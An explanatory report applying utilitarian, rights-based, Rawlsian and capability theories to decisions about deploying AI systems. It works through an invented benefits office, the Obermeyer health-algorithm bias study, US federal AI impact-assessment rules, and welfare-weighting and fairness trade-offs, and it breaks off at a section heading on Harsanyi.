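# How utilitarian, rights-based, Rawlsian and capability approaches constrain decisions to deploy AI systems

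## The four approaches and the decision they judge

A deployment decision is a choice about whether to put an AI system into use, for whom, with what safeguards, and when to stop. A hospital makes one when it buys software that reads chest scans. So does a police force that connects its cameras to a face-recognition service, or a city that uses a model to select which benefit claims its staff will investigate. Four philosophical approaches to judging such choices come up often in writing about technology: utilitarianism, which looks to the total welfare of everyone affected (how well their lives go); theories of individual rights; the theory of justice of the American philosopher John Rawls; and the capability approach of the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum. Their founders wrote about laws, institutions and personal conduct, so applying them to software takes some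 work. This report uses them to judge the conduct of the people who deploy a system and does not consider whether a machine could do moral reasoning of its own.

### What a deployer can choose

Besides deploying a system fully or not at all, a deployer can limit it to certain people or tasks, add safeguards such as human review and appeals, run a trial first, or withdraw it later. One insurer in New Zealand let its system pay the claims it approved, and sent every claim the system would have rejected to an employee for a full review. Almost 95% of claims were then approved almost immediately, and each refusal still came with reasons and an employee accountable for it. This worked because the insurer knew that fraudulent claims were rare, so paying a few by mistake cost less than checking them all. A hospital could not do the same by issuing diagnoses automatically and having doctors check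 only the patients the system had cleared, because a wrong diagnosis is itself harmful.

Trials and withdrawal matter because people know little about a design's effects while it is still easy to change, and the design is harder to change by the time its effects are visible. The ride-hailing company Uber discovered only in 2014 that its pricing algorithm would raise fares on people trying to flee the scene of an attack. It set up a control room where an employee can switch the algorithm off in an emergency, though the response was slow at first.

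Who makes the decision also matters. People in need have a right to social benefits but no comparable right to a bank loan, so a benefits office may be unable to defend an error rate that a lender could.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*, the philosopher John Tasioulas (2022) complains that debate about AI is often reduced to fairness, meaning how a system treats some people compared with others. He points out that this leaves out whether anyone should use the system at all. Face recognition that worked equally well on every face might still violate privacy, and ranking job applicants by machine might disrespect them all equally. How a decision is made can also matter. Tasioulas suggests that accuracy may be nearly all that patients care about in cancer diagnosis, whereas a criminal sentence passed by a machine would lose something of value even if it were less biased than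 a judge's.

### Two kinds of error

Many of these systems sort people or cases into those that need attention and those that do not. They can produce false positives, where the system reports something that is not there, and false negatives, where it misses something that is. When staff are looking for wrongdoing, a false positive is a false flag, meaning that the system wrongly singles out a person for suspicion or investigation.

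Which error is worse depends on the use. In cancer screening, a false negative can lead to a death, while a false positive usually means another test and some weeks of worry. In fraud detection, a false negative costs the public some money, while a false positive harms one honest person. Most such systems produce a score, and the deployer picks the threshold above which staff will act. Lowering the threshold catches more real cases but also wrongly flags more people. The choice of threshold is therefore part of the deployment decision, even when it looks like a technical setting.

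Suppose a tax office runs a model over 10,000 returns, of which 100 are fraudulent. The model catches 90 of the frauds. It also flags 5% of the 9,900 honest filers, or 495 people, so about 85% of the 585 people flagged have done nothing wrong. Overall accuracy is a poor guide here, because the model classifies about 95% of the returns correctly, while a rule that flags nobody would classify 99% correctly. Suppose also that the honest filers fall into a large group and a small one.

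| Honest filers | Number | False flags | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large group | 9,000 | 360 | 4% |
| Small group | 900 | 135 | 15% |
| All | 9,900 | 495 | 5% |

The small group makes up 9% of the honest filers but receives 27% of the false flags, a disparity that the bottom row alone does not show.

A gap like this can arise without anyone intending it. Developers usually train a model to keep its average error low, and a group that supplies 9% of the cases has little effect on that average. Its members may also be scarce in the training data. In *Ethical Lenses*, a guide for people who design technology, Vallor, Raicu and Green give the example of face recognition, which developers typically train on unrepresentative data and which is then far less accurate for some groups than for others. The model may also predict the wrong thing. In American health care, some models estimated how ill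 patients were from past spending on their care. Less money had been spent on Black patients, so they got lower scores than white patients who were no sicker. Sometimes honest members of a small group resemble fraudsters in the available records, as someone with four employers and irregular pay might.

### The founding texts

**Utilitarianism.** Mill's *Utilitarianism* holds that actions are right in proportion to how much they tend to promote happiness, by which Mill meant pleasure and the absence of pain. Jeremy Bentham had already described how to calculate this in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*. The legislator takes one affected person and lists each pleasure and pain the act would cause, valuing each by how intense, lasting, certain and near it is. The legislator also counts the further pleasures and pains that would follow from these, works out the balance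 for that person, repeats the exercise for everyone else affected, and adds up the results. Bentham did not expect anyone to do this before every judgment, only to come as near to it as practice allows. Bentham's successor Henry Sidgwick argued in *Methods of Ethics* that if the aim is the greatest surplus of pleasure over pain, all pleasures and pains must be comparable in quantity, at least roughly.

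Many later utilitarians count satisfied preferences instead of pleasures, a version that Tasioulas suspects is close to the default among leading figures in AI. Economists write the adding-up as a social welfare function, a formula that turns everyone's welfare into one number. Whatever the measure, the utilitarian's question about a deployment is the same: *which of the available options produces the most welfare in total?*

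**Rights.** Immanuel Kant gave the classic statement of what people owe each other in *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), where he wrote that we must treat humanity always as an end and never only as a means. We may use people, as anyone who hires a builder does, but it is wrong to use them in ways they could not possibly agree to, such as by making them a lying promise, which is Kant's example. Vallor and colleagues describe a similar modern case, in which a bank's virtual assistant poses as a human. They ask whether customers could rightly feel wronged even if they lost no money, and on Kant's reasoning they could.

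Robert Nozick, the American libertarian, turned this idea into a theory of side constraints: limits on what anyone may do to a person, whatever the total benefit. The argument starts from the separateness of persons. I may accept a painful operation now for better health later, because the same person pays and gains. Across different people no such balancing is possible, Nozick held, because there is no larger social being who enjoys the gain. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* explains, these rights are negative. They forbid things that others might do to a person, and they give nobody a claim to help. Most people who appeal to rights today want a longer list than Nozick's. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who described rights as trumps that an individual holds against collective goals, defended a far more egalitarian politics. Courts,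 for their part, allow governments to interfere with many rights if the interference passes a proportionality test, which asks among other things whether it is necessary and not excessive. For all of them the question is: *does this deployment do something to a person that the total benefit cannot justify?*

**Rawls.** Rawls imagined people choosing the principles of their society from behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing their own class, talents or beliefs. In *Justice as Fairness*, an extract from *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1971) argued that nobody in that position would have reason to accept a lasting loss just to raise the total. They would choose two principles instead. In the final wording, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls* reproduces, the first gives each person the same claim to a fully adequate scheme of equal basic liberties. The second allows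 social and economic inequalities only if they attach to positions open to all under fair equality of opportunity and are to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged. This last condition is the difference principle.

The order is strict. Liberties come before opportunity, and opportunity before the difference principle, so a government may not exempt students from a military draft on the ground that educated civilians make the economy grow. Rawls measures advantage in primary goods, which are rights, liberties, opportunities, income, wealth and the social bases of self-respect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference principle with imaginary economies. In one of them three groups earn 30,000, 90,000 and 150,000, and in another 20,000, 100,000 and 500,000. If the groups are equal in size, the second economy has more than twice the total income, yet the difference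 principle selects the first, where the poorest do better. Rawls meant the principles for the basic structure, the main institutions of a society taken together, and it is not obvious how they carry over to a single system in a single office. Someone who does carry them over will ask: *does the deployment respect equal liberties and fair opportunity, and does any other option leave the least advantaged better off?*

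**Capabilities.** Sen started from the idea that people with equal goods can differ in what they are able to do. In *Equality of What?* (1979), he considers a person with a physical disability who has the same income as everyone else. If extra money brings this person less additional happiness than it would bring others, a utilitarian will give them less of it. The difference principle gives them nothing extra on account of the disability. Someone who wants to equalise happiness will help only if the person is less happy than others, which may not be the case if they have a cheerful temperament. Sen argues that if we still think the person is owed something, the reason must be what they are unable to do. He uses the term "basic capabilities" for what the other measures miss, such as being able to move about, get enough food and take part in the life of the community.

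A capability, then, is a real opportunity to do or be something a person has reason to value. How far a resource becomes a capability depends on conversion factors such as health, climate or local transport. Sen declined to fix a universal list. Nussbaum drew one up, with ten central capabilities, and holds that a just society secures each of them for everyone up to a threshold. The question for a deployer is: *what will each person actually be able to do and be once the system is in use?*

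### When a minority loses so that others gain

In the tax office example, we can suppose that the recovered money does more good across the whole public than the false flags do harm.

A utilitarian will tell the office to go ahead unless another option does better still. The fear and expense of the 135 wrongly flagged people in the small group, and whatever follows from these, count in full, but no more than anyone else's. Who these people are matters only if it affects the total. Sen observes that, for a utilitarian, even the smallest gain in the total outweighs the most blatant inequality. Sidgwick did think that equality should decide between options with equal totals, and added that this is less rare than it sounds, because our estimates are so rough that two options will often look equally good.

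Someone who starts from rights will first ask what happens to a person who is flagged. If the office only sends a letter asking for a receipt, it probably violates nobody's rights, and the uneven error rate may then be unobjectionable unless the office is discriminating. If the office freezes bank accounts without a hearing, neither Nozick nor Dworkin would accept the recovered money as sufficient justification.

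A Rawlsian first checks whether the decision affects basic liberties. Having people arrested based on a tax office's score would do so, and no economic gain can justify that. If only money is at stake, the answer depends on who is in the small group. If its members are casual workers on low pay, Rawls rules out offsetting their hardship with a greater total good. If they are wealthy people with complicated investments, the difference principle gives them no special protection, even though they are a minority.

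The capability approach considers what a flagged person cannot do while the inquiry lasts. Someone with savings may lose little, while someone without may be unable to pay the rent. This focus does not by itself settle the decision. Sen says that an index of capabilities could be added up in the utilitarian way or used to put the worst-off first, and he presents equality of basic capabilities as only a partial guide to what is good. Nussbaum provides a firm prohibition by setting a threshold and holding that pushing some people below it is an injustice, even if many others gain.

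### Why some authors prefer middle-level theories

Some philosophers of technology doubt that the most abstract principles help much with a choice like this. Telling a design team to bring about the best consequences is sound advice, but it does not help much when the team cannot yet foresee them. Telling the team to respect everyone's rights does not settle what they should do when one person's privacy conflicts with another's safety, because the general theory does not assign weights to those rights.

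These philosophers prefer what they call middle-level theories, which are narrower than Kant's imperative or Mill's principle and broader than a rule for one product. Their usual examples are Rawls's theory of justice and the capability approach; another is Philip Pettit's account of freedom as not being subject to another's arbitrary power. Such theories deal with a limited set of moral questions in a social and economic setting, and they determine which facts the user has to collect. Someone applying the difference principle has to find out who is worst off and what the system does to their income and opportunities. Someone applying the capability approach has to find out whether people can actually use the appeal procedure that exists on paper. The difference from the utilitarian and rights-based approaches seems to me one of degree, though, because social welfare functions and the legal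 tests for interfering with rights also turn general principles into something an office can apply.

Even a middle-level theory does not tell designers exactly what to build. Published AI guidelines largely use the same words, such as fairness, transparency and privacy, but differ on what those words require. To build a system that protects privacy, designers have to decide what they are protecting people from (exposure, biased decisions, the pressure of being watched) and then choose a measure for each, such as blurring the data until nobody can pick out an individual. Those measures can conflict with other aims. For instance, to check whether a model treats men and women equally, an office needs to know who is a man and who is a woman, which is personal information it might otherwise never have collected.

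## Setting out the options, the people affected and the baseline

All four questions in the previous section compare one course of action with another, for certain people, on some scale. So before applying any of them, a deployer has to write down the options, the people each option affects, the outcome to measure, and the baseline, which is what would happen to the same people if the system were not deployed. Mistakes in these can lead to a bad answer even if the deployer applies a good ethical theory carefully. A deployer who wants a particular answer can also often get it by choosing the options, people, outcome or baseline to suit it.

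### An invented benefits office

From here on, this report uses the example of a fictional benefits office, with invented figures. The office serves 90,000 claimants in one group and 10,000 in a poorer one. Caseworkers currently decide every claim, and the office is considering three automated replacements, all online only.

| Option | Average welfare, large group | Average welfare, small group | Reads linked bank and health records | Hearing | Small-group members unable to claim unaided |
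|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | 60 | 40 | No | Yes | 300 |
| Full automation | 64 | 34 | Yes | No | 1,500 |
| Automation with human review of refusals | 62 | 43 | Yes | Yes | 1,500 |
| Form-only system with the same review | 61 | 42 | No | Yes | 1,500 |

Welfare here is a score from 0 to 100. The averages include people who never manage to claim. The form-only system uses only what claimants write on the application.

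### How the lists can settle the verdict

Suppose the managers show their board only two options, caseworkers and full automation. The board must then weigh a gain of four points for each of 90,000 people against a loss of six points for each of 10,000. If the managers add an option with human review of refusals, both groups do better on average than they do now, so the small group's loss came from one particular design. The form-only system also belongs in the table because it shows that reading everybody's bank and health records gains each group only one point. Without it, the board might assume that automation requires linking records. The list still lacks an option that keeps the office's counter open. The software doesn't require the office to close it, and someone should find out what keeping it open would cost before treating the 1,500 as a given.

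The system affects more people than the claimants. Partners and children live on the payments. Relatives will have to help with the online form, and anyone who shares a bank account with a claimant will have their transactions read as well. Caseworkers may lose their jobs, and taxpayers pay for everything. The easiest people to miss are those who do not use the system. Someone who gives up at the login page is not counted as a refused claim, so the office's refusal rate and satisfaction scores may improve as the people with the most trouble drop out. To find them, the office has to look outside its own records, for instance by comparing the number of claims with an estimate of how many people are eligible.

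The baseline is hard to establish. Suppose many caseworkers are about to retire and the office has no money to replace them. Claims would then wait for months, and average welfare might fall to 55 in the large group and 30 in the small one. Compared with that, full automation is a gain of nine points for the large group and four for the small, although the small group still ends up at 34. The forecast could be honest, but it could also be an excuse if the people proposing the system cut the staff themselves, so the office should say why the baseline would come about and who could change it. The opposite mistake is to compare a system with an office that never errs. Amsterdam's caseworkers, for example, were already biased before the city tried a welfare-fraud model.

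The baseline matters less to some theories than to others. If refusing a person without a hearing wrongs them, it does so no matter how long they would have waited under the baseline.

### A health programme that measured the wrong thing

Developers can choose the wrong outcome to measure without anyone noticing, as happened with American health-care models that used past spending as a measure of illness. Many US health systems run programmes that give patients with complicated illnesses extra nursing and appointments. Places are expensive, so the health systems use commercial software to find the patients who need one most. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers, Vogeli and colleagues (2019) examined a widely used product. Outside researchers rarely see such a system's inputs and objective, but this team had the scores, the insurance claims behind them and the medical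 records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital.

The software used one year's insurance claims, but not race, to predict each patient's total medical costs for the next year. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

The score predicted cost about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. But the score understated Black patients' need relative to white patients'. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients 3.8, and the Black patients' diabetes and high blood pressure were also more severe. The two results differ because cost depends on how much care people receive when they are ill. Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients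 cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. They suggest several reasons, including transport, demands from jobs and childcare, distrust of the health system, and how doctors perceive Black patients. Given that difference, a model that predicts cost accurately will underestimate how ill Black patients are.

To see how much this mattered, the researchers simulated a fairer selection. They replaced healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until patients at the cut-off were equally ill. The share of automatically selected patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation relied on hindsight about who was ill, so a working model would achieve less. The team therefore trained three new models in the same way, changing only what each one predicted.

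| What the model predicts | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the Black share of patients the model flagged. It also made the model somewhat worse at finding expensive patients, which is a drawback for a hospital that mainly wants to save money. When a hospital chooses which measure to predict, it is therefore deciding what the programme is for, whether or not it realises this.

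The doctors corrected little of this. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking at random among patients with similar scores would have produced 18.3%, a difference the researchers could not distinguish from chance, while picking those with the worst predicted health would have produced 26.9%.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. Black patients in its data had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When the researchers and the manufacturer had the model predict a mixture of health and cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. They planned to include the improvement in a later version of the product.

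Researchers have since used the case to look for general methods. In 2024, *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* examined how the choice of inputs affects which patients a model picks. In 2025, *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* tested a method for detecting a distorted outcome measure. A sample of 1,024 of the patients, about 3% of the data, was enough to identify the least biased of the three outcomes in the table above. A deployer could therefore run such a check before committing to a system, though it helps only if somebody has recorded a better measure to compare with.

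The benefits office could easily make a similar mistake by counting every refusal that nobody appeals as correct. Its decisions would then look most accurate for the claimants with the least time and confidence to appeal.

### What an average hides

Even with a good measure, the overall average hides what happens to the small group, as in the tax office example. Average welfare across all 100,000 claimants rises from 58 with caseworkers to 61 with full automation, even though the small group loses six points.

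Splitting the figures by group reveals the loss again, but a group average can also hide losses within the group. With automation and human review, the small group's average rises from 40 to 43, while the number who cannot claim unaided rises from 300 to 1,500. Suppose none of these people finds help, and each ends up with a welfare of 10. The other 9,700 members then average about 41 with caseworkers, and the other 8,500 would average about 49 with the new system. Almost nobody gains the average three points, because most of the group gains about eight and 1,200 people lose about 31 each.

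The average already includes those losses, so a utilitarian who trusts the scores may find it sufficient. Anyone who cares who is worst off, or whether some people fall below a minimum, also needs to know how many people lose, how much they lose, and how well off they are afterwards.

### What US agencies have to assess

The US federal government now requires its agencies to put much of this in writing. In April 2025 the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, which replaced a Biden administration memorandum and kept many of its safeguards. Its strictest rules apply to "high-impact" AI, meaning a system whose output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects, for example, people's rights, safety or access to services. OMB presumes that AI used to decide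 benefit claims or detect benefit fraud is high-impact, so all three of the invented office's systems would probably qualify if the office were a federal agency.

Before deploying such a system, an agency must complete an impact assessment covering at least:

- the purpose and expected benefit, compared with the agency's existing process
- the quality of the data and its fitness for the purpose, including what it contains about legally protected groups
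- possible effects on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties, and the effects of using or not using AI
- costs and any expected savings
- a schedule for reassessing the system
- the findings of a reviewer inside the agency who had no part in developing it
- the signature of the official who accepts the risk

Comparing the system with existing practice amounts to setting a baseline. OMB also tells agencies to use target variables that "anticipate real-world outcomes", which ought to catch a model that predicts cost when the agency cares about need. The required contents do not include rival designs, however. An agency could assess the version that reads bank and health records and never consider the form-only one. The GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found another weakness: as of January 2026, OMB's guidance did not specify which known privacy risks agencies should consider. (The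 European Union's nearest equivalent is the fundamental rights impact assessment.)

Beyond the assessment, agencies must test a high-impact system before use, monitor it, train the staff who operate it, and offer affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal "when appropriate". Full automation without a hearing would be hard to reconcile with the requirement for review and appeal. An agency that does not comply must stop using the system.

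The memorandum was still shaping agency rules in October 2026, but compliance was patchy. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put the practices in place. For *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, the government-technology news site FedScoop asked 28 agencies about their progress. Veterans Affairs had filled in the required fields for 90 deployed systems and had withdrawn four others from active use. The Department of Energy had relabelled two systems as not high-impact, which exempted them from the practices. Homeland Security and Justice were among the departments that had published no update.

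Much now depends on whether a use of AI is labelled high-impact. Agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI for 2025 and classed 445 as high-impact, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Another 110 belonged to categories that OMB presumes to be high-impact, but the agencies concluded that they were not. Many of these agencies argued that the AI was not the "principal basis" for a decision, as FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports. In August 2026 the federal personnel office similarly advised that software for evaluating job applicants is usually not high-impact if an official independently reviews the data and the reasoning before adopting the result, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an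 advocacy group, objected that such a tool can still strongly influence who gets the job.

The hospital data partly support that objection. Doctors there could review each patient's records and make their own decision, yet the racial make-up of the programme barely changed. The two cases differ, since the personnel office wants reviewers to examine the system's logic, while the hospital only asked doctors whether a patient would benefit. Still, an agency that relies on human review should measure how often its reviewers depart from the system's output. This includes the benefits office, where the small group's score of 43 depends on reviewers actually overturning bad refusals.

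Agencies can also waive a requirement. Under M-25-21, the agency's chief AI officer must first find in writing that meeting it would increase risks overall or unacceptably impede critical operations, then report the waiver to OMB within 30 days. Agencies had hardly used this power by April 2026. Homeland Security has since allowed its chief AI officer to waive any requirement of the department's own directive, including its bans on particular uses, according to FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (2026). These waivers must be consistent with government-wide policy, so OMB's conditions should still apply, though civil liberties lawyers doubt that they will restrain anyone.

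### Why a trial is itself a deployment

M-25-21 exempts pilot programmes from the minimum practices if they are small and short and the chief AI officer has certified them. The agency must still let people opt in and out where possible, and should apply the practices where practicable. This exemption could matter a lot because most uses in the 2025 inventory were still at the pilot stage or earlier.

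An agency has good reason to try a system on a few people first, but the trial has real consequences for those people. Suppose the benefits office tries full automation on one claimant in twenty, including 500 members of the small group. At the rates in the table, 75 of the 500 would be unable to claim without help, compared with 15 now, and the group's average welfare would be six points lower during the trial. A family behind on its rent could lose its home in that time. The office therefore owes the people in the trial the same analysis it would owe everybody, and a reason for choosing them.

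Trials can also produce misleading results. If participants sign up online, few people who struggle with online forms will take part, and the office will conclude that hardly anyone has difficulty. Running the software in the background while caseworkers keep deciding claims avoids wrongful refusals and lets the office compare the two sets of decisions. But a fully automated system would still read participants' bank and health records, and because nobody would have to use the online form, the office would learn nothing about who cannot. To find out, the office could invite a random sample of claimants to apply online, keep the counter open for anyone who gets stuck, and decide in advance how many people getting stuck would be enough to cancel the system.

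## Counting total welfare

To apply the utilitarian test, an assessor estimates everyone's welfare under each option, adds up the estimates and picks the option with the largest sum. If an option's results are uncertain, the assessor multiplies the welfare in each possible result by its probability before adding.

British officials do something similar with public money. Under the UK government's guidance on appraising proposals, the *Green Book* (2026), departments value each option's social costs and benefits in pounds where they can, discount later ones, subtract costs from benefits and rank the options by the result. "Business as usual" always stays on the shortlist as the baseline.

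For the benefits office, the sums come out like this, in millions of welfare points:

| Option | Large group (90,000) | Small group (10,000) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | 5.40 | 0.40 | 5.80 |
| Full automation | 5.76 | 0.34 | 6.10 |
| Automation with human review | 5.58 | 0.43 | 6.01 |
| Form-only system with review | 5.49 | 0.42 | 5.91 |

Full automation produces the highest total welfare. Compared with caseworkers, it gives the large group 360,000 more points and the small group 60,000 fewer, so the total rises by 300,000 even though each person in the small group loses six points. Its lead over human review is smaller, because the large group gains 180,000 points and the small group loses 90,000. The form-only system comes third because a utilitarian objects to reading people's bank and health records only if doing so makes someone's life worse. These totals cover only claimants.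 A complete assessment would add relatives, caseworkers and taxpayers, and the cost of employing reviewers might widen full automation's lead over human review.

### How group size drives the result

The large group has nine members for every one in the small group, so a change raises the total as long as each person in the small group loses less than nine times what each person in the large group gains. Full automation gives each person in the large group four more points, so the small group could drop from 40 to 4 before the total fell below the total under caseworkers.

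The verdict can also change even if the small group's situation stays the same. If the large group had 45,000 members instead of 90,000, full automation and human review would tie, and with fewer, human review would win. A utilitarian sees nothing odd in this, since fewer people would gain from automation. But if a claimant in the small group asks why the office refused her a hearing, the reason it gives will, in effect, be the number of other claimants.

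For the same reason, a small group has little influence on a model trained to keep its average error low. Suppose the small group makes up 10% of cases, and a revised model cuts the error rate in the large group from 5% to 4% but raises it in the small group from 10% to 18%. The average error falls from 5.5% to 5.4%, so training will favour the revision.

*Fair Classification and Social Welfare* (Hu and Chen, 2019) shows that for any decisions an error-minimising model makes, there is a set of weights on people's welfare under which a planner maximising the weighted sum would make the same decisions. Bentham weighted everyone's welfare equally, but the weights implied by a trained model may be unequal, and probably nobody chose them.

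Utilitarians also object to average accuracy, because it counts a missed cancer and an unnecessary second scan as one error each, though the missed cancer usually does more harm. The United Kingdom allocates donor livers using a score that is at least meant to add up the benefit to patients.

### Giving priority to the worse off

Someone who finds full automation's victory hard to accept can keep the adding-up and change what goes into it. Priority weighting counts a gain for more the worse off its recipient is. The usual formula is the isoelastic social welfare function:

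S = [U₁^(1−α) + U₂^(1−α) + … + Uₙ^(1−α)] ÷ (1 − α)

Here S is social welfare, each U is one person's welfare, and α, which is zero or more, sets how strongly the assessor dislikes inequality. The value of one extra point to a person at level U is proportional to U^(−α). When α is 0, every point counts the same and the formula is Bentham's plain sum. When α is 1, the formula would divide by zero, so economists add up logarithms instead. As α grows without limit, the formula approaches maximin, the rule that only the worst-off person matters.

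With α at 0.5, a point for a claimant at 34 counts about 1.4 times as much as a point for one at 64, and with α at 2, about 3.5 times as much. For each option, the next table gives the score that, if everyone had it, would be exactly as good as the option's unequal scores.

| Option | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | 58.0 | 57.8 | 57.6 | 57.1 |
| Full automation | 61.0 | 60.6 | 60.1 | 58.8 |
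| Automation with human review | 60.1 | 59.9 | 59.8 | 59.4 |
| Form-only system with review | 59.1 | 58.9 | 58.8 | 58.4 |

Human review ranks above full automation only when α exceeds about 1.4, and caseworkers rank above it only when α exceeds about 3.4. The form-only system never ranks first, because human review gives both groups a higher score.

These figures use a group's average for every member, which doesn't affect a plain sum but matters once the weights vary. Suppose again that everyone who cannot claim unaided ends up at 10, which means 300 people with caseworkers and 1,500 with any of the online systems. Human review then overtakes full automation only at about 1.8, because reviewing refusals does nothing for the 1,500 who never manage to apply, and the people it does help are better off than the group average suggested. Past about 1.9, caseworkers beat both, because the extra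 1,200 people left at 10 under the online systems weigh so heavily. An office that cares this much about its worst-off claimants should give help at the counter at least as much attention as the review of refusals.

Public opinion is one guide to the choice of α. In *What is the public's social welfare function?*, Layard and Oparina (2026) told 2,068 British adults that raising someone's life satisfaction from 2 to 3 on a ten-point scale was worth 100, then asked them to rate each higher step. The median answer for the step from 9 to 10 was 49, and the answers as a whole implied an α of 0.48. At that value, full automation still ranks well ahead. About a fifth of respondents said the question made no sense to them at all, and their answers showed no dislike of inequality. But even the answers of those who found it completely clear implied an α of only 0.61.

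Another British survey found stronger aversion to inequality. In *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment*, Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues (2025) asked 300 people to choose between a policy that gave everyone the same life satisfaction and one that left some people better off and others worse off. Layard and Oparina compared these results with their own. If raising someone's life satisfaction from 2 to 4 is worth 100, they report, then raising someone's from 8 to 10 is worth between about 2 and 12 on Cooper and colleagues' data, and more than 50 on their own. In the isoelastic formula, 2 to 12 corresponds to an α of very roughly 1.8 to 3.3, which would rule out full automation on the group averages. Research on income shows a similar difference between methods. For an office that wanted to follow public opinion, the answer would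 depend on how researchers asked the question.

The formula also assumes that α stays the same whatever the general level of welfare. *Endogenous Inequality Aversion* (2026), which covers triage among other choices, proposes functions in which inequality aversion can rise or fall with that level.

### Why a classical utilitarian rejects the weighting

For a classical utilitarian, a welfare score already measures how much good something does a person. If a payment helps a poor claimant more than a comfortable one, the scores reflect that, and giving extra weight to low scores counts the same fact twice. The weighting can also reduce total welfare. At an α of 1.4, the assessor would rather give one point to someone at 34 than two points to someone at 64. If the assessor applies the weighting to one person's possible futures, it can lead them to reject the gamble with the highest expected welfare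 for that person, even though no one else is involved.

Defenders of priority reply that a benefit of a given size matters more morally when it goes to someone worse off, and that saying so does not measure the benefit's size twice. I don't think either side can prove its case from the formula, which works equally well with α at 0 or at 2.

An extra £100 usually does more for a poor person than for a rich one, which economists call the diminishing marginal utility of money. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance: discounting* cites estimates between 1.0 and 1.5 for how fast the value of extra consumption falls, and adopts 1.0. At that rate, an extra pound is worth three times as much to someone living on £10,000 as to someone living on £30,000. A utilitarian makes this adjustment when converting pounds into welfare, then adds up the welfare without further weighting.

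Giving extra weight to poorer people because money is worth more to them is easily confused with giving their welfare special priority, since the mathematics looks the same. In 2023 OMB published a formula for weighting costs and benefits by income. The formula assumed that everyone has the same utility function and added up utilities without weighting them, so poorer households got extra weight only because an additional dollar adds less welfare as income rises. Cordes (2026) reports in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship* that the government withdrew the guidance in January 2025. The benefits office's scores are already in units of welfare, so they include this adjustment, and the poorer group still loses.

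### When a fairness rule lowers everyone's welfare

Many computer scientists would instead address the small group's loss by requiring parity, which limits the gap between groups in some rate, such as the share of applicants a model approves. But narrowing the gap can leave both groups worse off. Suppose a model approves 60% of one group and 40% of another, and a stricter version approves 45% and 38%. The stricter version shrinks the gap from 20 points to 7 while approving fewer applicants from both groups.

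Hu and Chen showed that this can happen when developers use a standard method to impose parity. They treated approval as a benefit, so a group's welfare was the share of its members approved. Their model, a support vector machine, draws a straight boundary between approvals and refusals, and the fairness constraint limits how strongly group membership is related to distance from that boundary. They gradually tightened the constraint and tracked which applicants' decisions changed.

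Hu and Chen proved that whenever a fairness constraint affects the model at all, some further tightening reduces accuracy without changing any decision. Other tightenings turn an approval into a refusal, with no new approval to offset it. When they compared men and women in the Adult data set, a standard test set, each group's welfare rose and fell unpredictably as the constraint tightened. They conclude that a stricter constraint can leave both groups and the model's owner worse off. Someone who always prefers the "fairer" model will therefore sometimes violate the Pareto principle, the rule that one should prefer one option to another if everyone affected does.

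The result shows that a smaller gap is not always an improvement. It does not show that parity rules usually do harm, and it is no objection to first discarding the options that are worse for everybody and then using parity to choose among the rest. The measure of welfare also ignores how the same decision can affect people differently. A loan can help a borrower who can repay it and ruin one who cannot, and in fraud detection a "positive" result is bad news for the person flagged. *A Justice-Based Framework for the Analysis of Algorithmic Fairness-Utility Trade-Offs* (Hertweck, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) therefore calls for decision makers to state how they measure benefit to the people affected, and how they want it distributed, before they pick a fairness metric.

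Maximising welfare can conflict with fairness constraints even when the constraints are well chosen, as Liang and Lu (2024) show in *Algorithmic Fairness and Social Welfare*. Suppose there are two equally large groups of patients. In the first, 80% need a treatment, and in the second, 20% do, but the doctors know only which group each patient belongs to. To maximise welfare, they treat everyone in the first group and nobody in the second, which is the right decision for 80% of patients in each group. A rule requiring equal error rates forces them to treat the same share of both groups, which is the right decision for only half of all patients. Giving more priority to the worse-off group makes the conflict stronger.

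Liang and Lu think supporters of parity need a justification other than welfare, but they do not think this discredits parity. The example itself offers a possible justification, since a fifth of the second group are ill and go untreated purely because of the group they belong to.

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, suggest a compromise: setting a minimum rate for every group, such as the share of cancers a screening model must detect. A developer can then meet the standard by improving the service for the worst-served group, and has no reason to make it worse for anyone else just to close a gap. A utilitarian could accept such a minimum if it raised total welfare, but not if it lowered it.

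### Harsanyi's argument for adding

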